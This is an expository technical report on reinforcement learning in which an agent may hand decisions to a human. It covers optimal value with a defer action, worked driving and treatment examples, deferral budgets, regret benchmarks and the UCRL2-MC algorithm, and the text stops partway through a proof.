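# Reinforcement learning with the option to defer to a human: optimal value and regret

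## Deferral to a human as an action an agent can take

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. In the standard setting, the agent takes every action itself. In the theory covered by this report, the agent may also hand any decision to a human, usually for a penalty, and then continue from the situation that results from the human's action.

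The option to defer is useful when neither the agent nor the human is better in every situation. A car's software may hold a lane on an empty motorway more steadily than a tired driver, but do worse than the driver at a junction where a police officer is waving traffic through a red light. In *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*, Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2022) use driving as their motivating case and argue that a machine and a human who split the actions between them may do better than either would alone. How much better depends on the human, and theorists measure this as a value. An agent that starts without knowing the human or the road will lose some performance while it learns, and theorists measure this loss as regret.

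### States, policies, value and regret

The usual model of repeated decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states s, actions a, a reward r(s, a), and a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state s′. For the car, a state might record speed, lane, weather and nearby traffic, and the actions might be braking, accelerating and steering. The reward might be a point for each stretch of road covered, minus a large penalty for a collision. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything about the past that still matters.

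A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The human also has a policy, μ. For example, a driver who brakes at a yellow light nine times out of ten has μ(brake | yellow light) = 0.9. By definition, μ need not be good, or even consistent.

Many results divide time into K episodes of H steps each, with a reset in between, so that the total number of steps is T = HK. An episode could be one commute, after which the car is back in its garage whatever happened on the way. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average from a given state to the end of the episode:

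V^π_t(s) = E[ r(s_t, a_t) + r(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + … + r(s_H, a_H) | s_t = s ]

The action value Q answers a slightly different question, namely what happens if the agent takes some particular action a now and follows π afterwards:

Q^π_t(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) V^π_{t+1}(s′)

V^μ is the value when the human drives alone. Some papers don't use episodes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), for example, considers a single endless sequence of decisions and multiplies a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, with γ slightly below 1, so that the infinite sum stays finite.

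Regret compares a learner with a benchmark, which is usually the best policy that someone with full knowledge of the MDP could have followed. If the learner uses policy π_k in episode k, and V* is the benchmark's value, then

Regret(T) = Σ_{k=1}^{K} [ V*(s_1) − V^{π_k}(s_1) ]

where s_1 is the state in which each episode starts. Theorists look for algorithms whose regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than T. Suppose it grows like √T. After 10,000 steps the learner has lost about 100 units of reward, or 0.01 per step, and after a million steps it has lost about 1,000, or 0.001 per step. The total loss keeps rising while the average loss goes to zero, and in that sense the agent has learned the task.

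When an agent can defer, its regret depends on whether the benchmark policy can defer too. A car that hands over to a human at the right moments can outperform the best policy that never hands over, so its regret against that policy would be negative. The best policy that may either act or defer in every state is a more demanding benchmark.

### What happens in one step

With a human on call, a single step runs as follows.

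1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It picks an ordinary action a, or it picks the extra action, "defer".
3. If it defers, the human chooses a according to μ(· | s).
4. The world moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), whoever chose a.
5. The agent observes a and s′, collects r(s, a), and pays the deferral penalty c if it deferred.

Seen from the agent's side, deferring behaves like any other action. It has an expected reward and a distribution over next states, and both are averages over what the human might do:

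r(s, defer) = Σ_a μ(a | s) r(s, a) − c

p(s′ | s, defer) = Σ_a μ(a | s) p(s′ | s, a)

An MDP with the option to defer to a human is therefore still an MDP, with one more action. Kosoy models deferral this way, as do Balazadeh and colleagues in different notation. An agent that knew μ and p could then plan with textbook methods, but the agent in these papers has to learn them. A general-purpose learning algorithm would work, but it would waste information. When the driver brakes on a wet road, the agent learns about both the driver and wet roads, and what it learns about wet roads is still useful when the software brakes. Balazadeh and colleagues therefore split each step into two layers, first who acts and then what the world does, and estimate the two separately.

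The penalty for deferring differs between papers. Balazadeh and colleagues minimise the sum of three penalties: one for what happens in the environment, one for each step that a given party is in control, and one for each change of control, because handovers burden the driver's attention. Since the last penalty depends on who was in control at the previous step, the state must include the previous controller. If changes of control carry no penalty and only human control is penalised, their model reduces to the one with the single penalty c. Kosoy subtracts nothing from the reward for a delegation and bounds the number of delegations separately.

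The averaging in the formulas for "defer" assumes that the human's choice depends only on the present state. A driver who has been at the wheel for five hours, or who has just been startled by an abrupt handover, doesn't fit this assumption. Balazadeh and colleagues note that adding information to the state can sometimes fix this (one could add hours driven, for example). Their model omits differences in reaction time between human and machine.

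### Who starts the handover, and who acts

Research on humans and learning machines covers several superficially similar arrangements. This report is about the one just described, in which the agent decides when to hand over control and the human's action then affects the environment.

Often the machine advises and the human decides. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, mention a program that gives a judge a risk score in a bail case. The judge makes every ruling, and the score affects the outcome only by influencing the judge. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* describes this as the reverse of deferral, because the expert accepts or rejects what the classifier proposes. Advice becomes relevant to deferral when the machine can also choose not to give it. Leaving the human alone is then a form of deferral, and it is natural to apply an intervention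 penalty β each time the machine advises or takes over.

A human can also interrupt the agent. García and Fernández, in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot whose trainer presses a joystick button when it misbehaves. The press counts as a punishment and gives the trainer control. The trainer then moves the robot somewhere suitable and presses a second button to let it continue learning. The agent does not need to recognise when it does not know what to do, but somebody has to watch it all the time, and García and Fernández point out that these methods have no rule for the best moment to step in.

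Finally, the human may only label or rate. Knox and Stone, in *The TAMER Framework*, let a trainer shape an agent's behaviour purely through signals of approval and disapproval. The best-known related method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped produce ChatGPT. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as fitting a model of reward to human feedback and then optimising the policy against that model. A rating can change the agent's later actions, but it can't rescue the agent from its current state, because the environment still responds to the agent's own action.

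### Where the idea came from

The earliest precursor of deferral is in pattern recognition. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and can reject a character, which means declining to name it. Chow gave a weight to each kind of error, each correct reading and each rejection. In a simple case, the loss is 0 for a correct reading, 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection. A machine that is right with probability q then has an expected loss of 1 − q if it answers, so it should reject whenever q is below 0.8.

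*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the work that followed and distinguishes two reasons to reject a case. The case may be ambiguous, because the classes overlap or the model is too simple to separate them, or it may be novel, unlike anything in the training data. More data of the same kind often does not reduce the ambiguity.

Clouse's dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), which later papers usually date to 1997, brought deferral to reinforcement learning. Its "ask for help" method lets a learner request an action from a teacher, carry it out as if it were the learner's own choice, and update its policy from the reward that follows. Clouse tried spreading the requests evenly over training, at a fixed percentage of steps. He also tried having the learner ask when the highest and lowest Q-values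 in the current state were close together, on the theory that an agent that sees little difference between its options is unsure which to take.

That second test is flawed because similar Q-values can mean either that the agent doesn't know which action is best or that the choice hardly matters, and asking is worthwhile only in the first case. García and Fernández illustrate this with mazes. A wrong turn in a well-connected maze adds only a step or two, so the true Q-values are close nearly everywhere and stay close however much the agent learns. In García and Fernández's own later algorithms, the agent instead asks when the current state is novel, meaning too far from any state in memory.

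Around 2000, a different community was working on adjustable autonomy, in which systems vary how much they decide for themselves. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the Electric Elves, office software that a research group at the University of Southern California used for over six months. Each user had a proxy program, Friday, that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for a talk and order lunch. Friday often lacked the information it needed, such as whether its user would make it to a meeting on time. The user had that information but didn't want constant interruptions.

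The first version of Friday learned from examples when to act and when to leave a decision to the user. After handing over a decision, it waited indefinitely for a reply, even while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone, but one Friday agent then mistakenly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a time-out. The designers replaced this approach with an MDP that weighed the quality of a decision against interruptions, delays and the chance of no reply. It could plan a sequence of actions, such as giving the user five minutes to reply, then postponing the meeting, then asking again.

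Scerri and colleagues say that this version consistently made sensible choices over many thousands of decisions. They built and used the system themselves, and "sensible" is a weaker claim than "optimal". Still, their model allows for a human who may not answer, which the five-step protocol above does not.

Classification and human judgment came together in Madras and colleagues' *Predict Responsibly*, which *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) credits as the first framework for "learning to defer". Their model either predicts or passes the case on, and the whole system, human included, is what they score. For each case i, let s_i be 1 if the model passes and 0 if it predicts. The training loss is then

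Σ_i [ (1 − s_i) · loss_model(i) + s_i · ( loss_human(i) + penalty ) ]

The older reject option uses a constant in place of the human's loss in this formula. Madras and colleagues prove that the two formulations are equivalent when the human's loss is the same on every case, because that loss can then be added to the penalty.

People are rarely equally reliable on every case. Madras and colleagues give the example of a program that detects melanoma but is unreliable on unpigmented tumours. Chow's rule would send all unpigmented tumours to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the program should answer despite its low confidence. In their set-up the doctor may also have test results that the program lacks, which can justify deferring even on a case that is fairly easy for the program. Recent work in this line includes *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional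 Advice* (2026).

### Why a sequence of decisions is harder

In the melanoma example, who reads one image does not affect the next patient's skin, so it is enough to ask who would do better on each case. In an MDP, the human's action helps determine the next state, so deferring can lead to states the agent would otherwise never have reached, some of which may call for further deferrals.

One of Friday's early failures shows what goes wrong when a system doesn't account for this. A Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Each time, it correctly applied a rule it had learned, but a single long delay would have been far less of a nuisance.

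The same thing can happen with handovers. Suppose the car comes to a fork where one road is a motorway and the other leads through a town. The software always takes the motorway and earns 1 point at the fork. The driver handles the fork more smoothly and earns 3, but takes the town road half the time. Deferring carries a penalty of c = 1. From the motorway onwards the software earns 10. In town it earns only 2, while the driver would earn 8, or 7 after the penalty.

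If only the fork mattered, the car should defer, because deferring is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and acting is worth 1. Over the whole journey, however, acting is worth 1 + 10 = 11, while deferring is worth 2 at the fork plus an even chance of 10 or 7 afterwards, an expected total of 10.5, so the car should keep control. The car also has to plan for the town before it decides at the fork. If it could not defer again in the town, the 7 would fall to 2 and deferring at the fork would be worth only 8.

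If the car's driver instead always takes the motorway, deferring at the fork is worth 2 + 10 = 12. This reverses the answer, although the road, the software and the penalty are unchanged.

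## How the best achievable value depends on the human's policy

At the fork, the car had to know what the town would be worth before it could decide who should take the turn. An agent can find the best achievable value in any episode the same way, by starting at the last step and working backwards. Let V*_t(s) be the optimal value with deferral, counted from state s at step t. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so V*_{H+1} = 0. If the agent takes action a itself and chooses as well as possible from then on, it can expect

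Q*_t(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) V*_{t+1}(s′)

If it defers, it can expect the average of these values under μ, minus the penalty c. The optimal value is the larger of the two:

V*_t(s) = max{ max_a Q*_t(s, a), Σ_a μ(a | s) Q*_t(s, a) − c }

This is the Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning in an MDP, with a defer action added. Q*_t includes V*_{t+1}, which reflects later deferrals and their penalties. The agent therefore compares deferring now with acting now and perhaps deferring later.

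Balazadeh and colleagues solve a version for teams of any size, in which each step involves choosing who takes control from everyone available. *Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) replaces the human with an arbitrary default policy, such as a handcrafted program or random choice, and the same averaging appears.

### When deferring cannot help

Suppose the agent knows r and p and can take every action the human might take, and the human sees only the state s. Then deferring with a penalty of zero or more never gives a higher value than the agent's best action, however good the human is.

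The proof needs only the fact that an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The human's term in the Bellman equation is an average of the values Q*_t(s, a), so

Σ_a μ(a | s) Q*_t(s, a) − c ≤ max_a Q*_t(s, a) − c ≤ max_a Q*_t(s, a)

and the agent loses nothing by acting at step t. This holds in every state at step H, then at step H − 1, and so on back to the start. The optimal value with deferral therefore equals the optimal value of the same MDP without it. At c = 0 the two choices can tie, but only in states where the human always picks one of the best actions.

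This holds even for a perfect expert, since the agent could work out the expert's policy and follow it without the penalty for deferring. Jacq and colleagues define the "lazy-gap" as the best action's value minus the average value of the default policy's actions. It is never negative, and it measures how much value the agent loses by deferring for one step.

For deferral to pay, then, at least one of these conditions has to fail, or acting has to carry a charge of its own.

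### Why deferral can pay

Deferring can help when the agent does not know the model. Suppose a car reaches an unfamiliar roundabout where one of two exits leads to the motorway, worth 1, and the other to a dead end, worth 0. If the car considers each exit equally likely to lead to the motorway, either choice has an expected value of 0.5. A local driver who picks the right exit nine times out of ten gets 0.9 on average, so deferring is better at any penalty below 0.4. Once the car has seen where one exit leads, it knows where both lead, and the no-gain result applies again.

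The missing knowledge can also be about what the human wants. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot is unsure how much a human values an action. It can carry out the action, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot believes the value is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Then acting and switching off are both worth 0 on average. If the human knows the value and always decides correctly, waiting is worth σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, because the human allows the good actions and stops the bad ones. The paper also considers a noisy human, who makes more mistakes when the stakes are small. When the robot's belief has mean zero, waiting is still best at every level of noise and uncertainty. If the belief favours acting or switching off, a noisy human will sometimes overrule a good guess, and with enough noise the robot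 does better to decide alone.

Deferral can also pay when somebody else has fixed the machine's policy. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, have in mind a treatment policy that its developers trained on data from several hospitals and now want to use at a new one. The patients there may differ, and regulation may prevent major changes to the policy, so all that remains to be learned is when to use it. If m(a | s) is the machine's fixed policy, the Bellman equation becomes

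V*_t(s) = max{ Σ_a m(a | s) Q*_t(s, a), Σ_a μ(a | s) Q*_t(s, a) − c }

The equation now compares two averages, and either can be larger. The agent should defer in exactly the states where the human's average exceeds the machine's by more than c. Joshi and colleagues use this comparison, but they have to estimate the model from records, so their system defers when the probability that deferring is better exceeds a threshold. They suggest a smaller c in critical care than in chronic care, so that the system defers more readily. The same equation applies to a machine that lacks some of the human's actions, such as a car that cannot wave another driver through.

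In other cases the human has information that the state leaves out. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) gives a small example, restated here so that higher numbers are better. A hidden condition is present half the time. Treating is worth 2 when the condition is present, not treating is worth 1 when it is absent, and the wrong choice is worth 0 in either case. A machine that cannot see the condition averages 1 if it always treats and 0.5 if it never does. The human sees the condition and makes the right choice with probability 0.5 + g, averaging 0.75 + 1.5g. This is better than both of the machine's options when g exceeds 1/6. At g = 0.3, the human averages 1.2.

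The averaging formula also fails when the human has private information. At g = 0.3 the human treats half of all patients, so averaging the machine's two values under μ gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, well below 1.2. The formula ignores that the human uses private information to choose the right patients to treat. An agent facing such a human has to estimate the value of deferring directly from what happens after it defers.

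Records of the human's past decisions can also mislead the machine. The patients whom the human treated averaged 1.6 because most of them had the condition. If the machine took 1.6 as the expected value of treating any patient, it would treat everybody and get only 1. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* instead evaluates the machine's policy by the worst value that the hidden condition could plausibly produce, which in this example leaves the decision with the human.

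Unlike an unfamiliar roundabout, a hidden condition can differ with every patient, so the advantage of involving the human doesn't fade as the agent learns. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using human intuition for as long as it carries information about the task, even after the agent has finished building its model. The agent can do this without handing over control if it hears the human's intended action before choosing its own. It can then follow that action, ignore it or do the opposite. In *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022), the best policy of this kind does at least as well as both the human and the best policy that ignores the human. Doing the opposite can help because a human who is always wrong reveals the hidden condition just as fully as one who is always right.

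Finally, the penalty may apply to acting instead of deferring, as with the intervention penalty β. In episodes of fixed length H, this is equivalent to a deferral penalty of c = −β. An agent that defers N times acts H − N times, so its total penalty is β(H − N) = βH − βN. The term βH is the same for every policy, and the term −βN amounts to a bonus of β for each deferral. The equivalence fails when episodes can end early, because the agent can then also reduce its total penalty by finishing sooner.

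If acting carries a penalty β, the machine should defer wherever its advantage over the human is at most β, even if it has full knowledge and can take every action. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves a related guarantee, that optimal advice is always worth at least β more than leaving the human alone for the rest of the episode. Some papers reward deferral instead. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020), for example, adds a bonus to the doctor's reward whenever the program defers.

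Similar rules apply when a machine can either act or do nothing. In *Timing is Everything* (2022), one policy proposes an action and a second blocks it unless the gain in expected return exceeds the action's cost. The agents in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) stay silent unless speaking has a strictly positive advantage over silence.

### An example with two decisions

A car starts in clear weather and makes two decisions. Its software follows a fixed policy. In clear weather, the software earns 1.0 per decision and the human driver earns 0.8. In fog, the software earns 0.5 and the driver earns 0.9. If the software makes the first decision, the car enters fog with probability 0.5, perhaps because the software takes the faster valley road. If the driver makes it, the probability is 0.1. Otherwise the weather stays clear.

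Before any penalties, the driver alone is worth

0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.61

and the software alone is worth

1.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75

If the software can defer, at the second decision in clear weather it should still act, since acting is worth 1.0 and deferring is worth only 0.8 − c. In fog, deferring is worth 0.9 − c and acting is worth 0.5, so the software should defer as long as c is below 0.4.

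Suppose c = 0.1. The second decision is then worth 1.0 in clear weather and 0.8 in fog. Acting at the first decision is worth 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.90, and deferring is worth 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.68. Acting is better because the driver's greater success at avoiding fog adds only 0.08 to the expected value of the second decision, while deferring loses 0.2 immediately and incurs the 0.1 penalty.

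The best plan is therefore to act in clear weather and defer in fog. For a general c it is worth

1.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (0.9 − c) = 1.95 − 0.5c

and it remains the best plan until c reaches 0.4, where it is worth 1.75, the same as never deferring.

The driver's own value, V^μ, is a poor measure of how much the driver can add. If the driver improves from 0.8 to 0.9 in clear weather, V^μ rises from 1.61 to 1.80, but at c = 0.1 the optimal value stays at 1.90 because the software never hands over in clear weather. An equal improvement in fog raises the optimal value by 0.05, since fog occurs in half of all episodes.

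A second driver earns 0.85 in clear weather and 0.5 in fog, and finds the fog as rarely as the original driver. Alone, the second driver gets 1.665, more than the original. But with the second driver on call at c = 0.1, the software should never defer and gets 1.75. With the original driver on call, it gets 1.90, because that driver does well where the software does badly.

### The gain over the human alone

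The performance difference lemma, a well-known identity, gives the combination's gain over the human rather than its absolute value. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) proves the lemma for episodic problems, and *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves it for infinite-horizon problems with discounted rewards. Both papers credit it to Kakade and Langford (2002).

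The identity uses the advantage of an action over the human, Q^μ_t(s, a) − V^μ_t(s). This is the amount gained or lost if the agent takes action a once and the human makes every decision after that. For any policy π that acts in some states and defers in others,

V^π_1(s_1) − V^μ_1(s_1) = E_π[ Σ_{t: agent acts} ( Q^μ_t(s_t, a_t) − V^μ_t(s_t) ) ] − c · E_π[ number of deferrals ]

where V^π is net of penalties and V^μ is the human's value before penalties.

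To prove it, write down at every step the quantity

r(s_t, a_t) + V^μ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − V^μ_t(s_t)

and add these up over the episode. Each V^μ term after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving the total reward minus V^μ_1(s_1). Now take expectations one step at a time. When the agent takes action a in state s, the expected quantity is the advantage Q^μ_t(s, a) − V^μ_t(s). When the human acts, the actions follow μ, and the average of Q^μ under μ is V^μ, so the expected quantity is zero. Subtracting c for each deferral completes the proof.

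In the weather example, acting first has an advantage of 0.24 over the driver, because the software's move followed by the driver's is worth 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.85, compared with 1.61 for the driver alone. Acting again in clear weather, which occurs half the time, has an advantage of 0.2. Deferring in fog, which occurs the other half, only subtracts the penalty c. The total gain is therefore 0.24 + 0.1 − 0.5c = 0.34 − 0.5c, and adding the driver's 1.61 gives 1.95 − 0.5c, as before.

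If deferring is free, an agent that acts only where its advantage is zero or more never does worse than the human. It may still do worse than the optimum, because the advantage assumes that the human makes all the later decisions. If deferring carries a penalty c, the best policy sometimes acts even where the advantage is negative. For example, the software's advantage in fog is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so it should drive there once c exceeds 0.4.

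The identity also shows when the agent should never act. If no action's advantage over the human exceeds the intervention penalty β, the agent should always defer. If some advantage exceeds β in a state that can arise, acting there once is better than always deferring. Jacq and colleagues prove the equivalent result for lazy-MDPs. In the weather example the largest advantage is 0.24, so if the driver values being left alone at more than 0.24 per decision, the agent should let them drive the whole way.

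### The penalty as the price of a limited budget

So far c has been a given number, but it is often hard to say what a minute of a driver's attention is worth. It may be easier to say how often the driver is willing to help, which is closely related to c.

For a fixed policy π, let R_π be the expected reward before penalties and N_π the expected number of deferrals. The policy's value, R_π − c N_π, is a straight line in c with slope −N_π. The optimal value at each c is the highest of these lines, so it is a convex function of c. It is piecewise linear because it is enough to consider finitely many policies. It never rises, because none of the lines does, and it falls as long as the best policy defers at all. Away from the corners, its slope is minus the expected number of deferrals under the best policy.

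The table shows the whole curve for the weather example, including negative values of c, where the agent receives a bonus for deferring.

| Deferral penalty c | Best policy | Optimal value | Expected deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.24 | always defer | 1.61 − 2c | 2 |
| −0.24 to −0.2 | act first, then defer | 1.85 − c | 1 |
| −0.2 to 0.4 | act in clear, defer in fog | 1.95 − 0.5c | 0.5 |
| above 0.4 | never defer | 1.75 | 0 |

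The slope rises from −2 to 0 as c increases, so a higher penalty never leads to more deferrals. The policy changes abruptly at the corners. Raising c from 0.1 to 0.3 does not change behaviour, but raising it from 0.39 to 0.41 ends deferral.

Suppose now that there is no penalty but the agent may defer at most D times per episode on average. For any c of zero or more, a policy that respects the limit satisfies

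R_π ≤ R_π − c N_π + cD ≤ V*(c) + cD

where V*(c) is the optimal value at penalty c. The best value within the budget is therefore no more than the smallest value of V*(c) + cD over all c ≥ 0. If the agent may randomise between policies, it can reach this bound. The c that gives the smallest value is called the multiplier, or shadow price, of the budget, and it measures how much a slightly larger budget would be worth per extra deferral.

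For a budget of D = 0.25 in the weather example, V*(c) + 0.25c is smallest at c = 0.4, where it equals 1.75 + 0.1 = 1.85. The agent achieves this value by deferring with probability 1/2 whenever it meets fog. One more deferral would add 0.4, the driver's advantage over the software in fog. With a budget of 0.5 or more, the agent can defer every time it meets fog and get 1.95, so further deferrals add nothing and the multiplier can be zero.

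Research on gathering information uses the same argument. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) shows that a penalty per sample acts as the Lagrange multiplier on an expected budget. If the best policy under the penalty uses exactly the budget on average, it is also the best policy within that budget. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) applies the argument to ordering medical tests one at a time. Chen and colleagues apply it to advice, with β as the multiplier on the number of times the machine may give advice.

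A limit on the average number of deferrals is weaker than a limit on every episode. Chen and colleagues motivate their budget with a person who wants advice at most D times in H steps, but they constrain only the expected number, so a single episode may exceed D. Over 100 weather episodes, deferring in fog means about 50 deferrals but could by chance mean 60, so someone who can answer only 50 calls needs a hard limit. Bingham treats the two problems separately and notes that the best value under a hard limit can be lower than under the same limit on average, but never higher. The exact link between budget and multiplier holds only for the average limit.

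The right penalty for deferring can also vary over time. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), experts work through a queue of cases passed on by a language model. The best policy defers a case when the expected loss from accepting the model's answer exceeds the marginal value of the expert capacity the case would use. That value depends on the time and the length of the queue. A constant penalty c is a reasonable substitute only when one call to the human barely delays the next.

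### What to measure regret against

Consider the three simplest policies in the weather example at c = 0.1. Acting in clear weather and deferring in fog is worth 1.90, never deferring is worth 1.75, and always deferring is worth 1.41 (the driver's 1.61 minus two penalties). Their regret over 100 episodes is as follows:

| Policy | Against the optimum with deferral (1.90) | Against the best policy without deferral (1.75) | Against the human before penalties (1.61) |
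|---|---|---|---|
| Act in clear, defer in fog | 0 | −15 | −29 |
| Never defer | 15 | 0 | −14 |
| Always defer | 49 | 34 | 20 |

Software that never defers loses 15 by not handing over to the human in fog. This loss shows up in the regret only when the benchmark is the optimum with deferral. Against the human, the software's regret is −14, which means it outperforms the human overall. To keep regret low against the optimum with deferral, an agent has to learn in which states deferring is worth the penalty. If it always defers or never defers, this regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

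Regret against the optimum also shows where a policy goes wrong. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* uses the same cancellation as the performance difference lemma, with the optimal value in place of the human's. Written for rewards, the result is

V*_1(s_1) − V^π_1(s_1) = E_π[ Σ_t ( V*_t(s_t) − Q*_t(s_t, choice_t) ) ]

where choice_t is the agent's action or "defer". For the policy that always defers, the first decision loses 1.90 − 1.68 = 0.22. The second loses 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 whenever the weather is clear, which is 90% of the time, and nothing in fog. The sum is 0.22 + 0.27 = 0.49 per episode, or 49 over 100. A mistake in a state that rarely comes up adds little, however bad it is.

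The best policy without deferral is a natural benchmark for deciding whether to have a human on call. In the example, having one adds 15 in value over 100 episodes, after subtracting penalties. This benchmark is too lenient for testing learning, because an agent can match it without ever finding out when the human is better.

Comparing an agent with the human alone makes sense when the human currently does the job and the main requirement is that the agent not make things worse. An agent that always defers incurs 0.2 in penalties per episode, so it fails this standard with a regret of 20 unless the benchmark also subtracts those penalties from the human's value. To keep its regret sublinear, the agent must either defer less and less often or make up for the penalties in states where it is better than the human. The standard also depends on how well the human performs. If the driver earned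 a reward of only 0.3 per decision, the driver's value would be 0.6, and software that never deferred would have a regret of −115 without having improved at all.

The best value achievable with deferral also depends on the machine's policy. Balazadeh and colleagues measure regret against the best way of switching between the given human and machine policies, which their algorithm does not retrain. In the example, 1.90 is the best value that this software and this driver can reach together. If the developers improved the software in fog from 0.5 to 0.9, it would reach 1.95 without deferring. A team that kept the old software and divided the work perfectly would still have zero regret against 1.90, but over 100 episodes it would earn 5 points less than the improved software.

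## Regret bounds when the human's behaviour has to be learned

The examples so far treated the driver's behaviour as known. The driver earns 0.9 in fog and takes the town road half the time. With a new owner, both figures are unknown, and the car can learn them only by handing over control, sometimes when it shouldn't. Balazadeh and colleagues proved an upper bound on the total loss from such mistakes when the human's policy and the environment's transition probabilities are both unknown at the start.

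### First who acts, then what happens

Let D now stand for the set of agents that can take control, such as the driver and the software. Each agent d follows a fixed policy μ_d, and the human's is μ, as before. The learner learns a switching policy, which picks the next controller d_t based on the state s_t and the previous controller d_{t−1}. That controller, rather than the learner, then chooses the action.

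1. In the switching layer, the learner picks d_t and pays a control penalty c(d_t) and a switching penalty x(d_{t−1}, d_t). Agent d_t then draws an action a_t from μ_{d_t}(· | s_t).
2. In the action layer, the environment returns the reward r(s_t, a_t) and moves to s_{t+1} with probability p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

In place of rewards, Balazadeh and colleagues use environment costs, which are rewards with the sign changed. The total for an episode is

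Σ_{t=1}^{H} [ r(s_t, a_t) − c(d_t) − x(d_{t−1}, d_t) ]

The benchmark is the best switching policy π* for the true human, the true machine and the true environment. If the learner uses switching policy π_k in episode k, its regret is

R(T) = Σ_{k=1}^{K} [ V^{π*}(s_1, d_0) − V^{π_k}(s_1, d_0) ]

where d_0 is whoever has control at the start. The learner records the action taken between the two layers, which is what lets it estimate the driver and the road separately.

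### How the algorithm works

The algorithm is called UCRL2-MC. UCRL2 is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), and MC stands for "multiple confidence sets". Before each episode, UCRL2-MC does the following:

1. It counts how often each agent has acted in each state and which actions it took, and how often each action in each state led to each next state.
2. It turns the counts into estimated probabilities. Where it has no data, it treats all outcomes as equally likely.
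3. Around each estimate it draws a confidence set, which contains every distribution close enough to the estimate to be plausible.
4. It finds the switching policy that would do best if the most favourable distributions in all these sets were true.

It then uses this policy for the whole episode and adds the new observations to its counts.

Closeness in the third step means the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. After n observations of something with m possible outcomes, the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more is at most

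2^m · exp(−nε²/2)

A driver with four possible actions has m = 4. Setting the formula to 0.05 gives a width of ε = 0.34 after 100 observations. For the environment, m is the number of possible next states. With 800 states, the width is still 0.33 after 10,000 observations. Reaching similar accuracy therefore takes about a hundred times as many observations for the environment as for the driver. In general, the width is about √(|A|/n) for an agent's policy and √(|S|/n) for the environment, up to logarithms. The algorithm's own sets are somewhat wider than in this example because they all have to hold at once in nearly every episode.

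The fourth step uses optimism. Suppose that at one junction the driver has braked 80 times out of 100, steered left 15 times and accelerated 5 times, and that braking is the best action and accelerating the worst. With a width of 0.34, the algorithm may move 0.17 of probability from the worst actions to the best one. It therefore plans as if the driver brakes 97% of the time, steers left 3% of the time and never accelerates. It also moves probability towards the most valuable next states of the road.

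Planning runs backwards through the episode, as in the Bellman equation. Let U_t(s, d) be the optimistic value at step t when d was the previous controller:

U_t(s, d) = max_{d′} { −c(d′) − x(d, d′) + max_{μ_{d′}} Σ_a μ_{d′}(a | s) [ r(s, a) + max_p Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) U_{t+1}(s′, d′) ] }

The two inner maximisations range over the confidence sets. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that this step-by-step calculation gives the best policy and the most favourable model together. It works because the sets are separate, so a favourable assumption about the driver at one junction does not restrict what the algorithm may assume at another.

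Optimism makes the algorithm try a driver it knows little about. With no data for a state, it plans as if the driver always takes the best action there, so it hands over control unless the penalties outweigh the benefit. If the driver is good, the handover was right. If not, each handover adds data that shrinks the confidence set, until the driver's optimistic value eventually falls below the software's.

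The counts combine all the steps of an episode, so the estimates only make sense if the driver follows the same rule at every step. If the driver acts differently just after a handover, the theorem still holds as long as those steps are counted separately.

### Deriving the regret bound

The proof assumes that each step's total cost lies between 0 and 1, so no mistake can change the value of an episode by more than H.

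**The sets contain the true values.** By the formula above, before episode k the probability that at least one set excludes the true value is at most δ/t⁶, where t is the number of steps so far and δ is a small number chosen in advance. This probability is too large to ignore only at the beginning, so Balazadeh and colleagues bound the regret of each of the first √(K/H) episodes by H, which adds at most √T in total. With very high probability, the true policies and probabilities lie in their sets in all later episodes.

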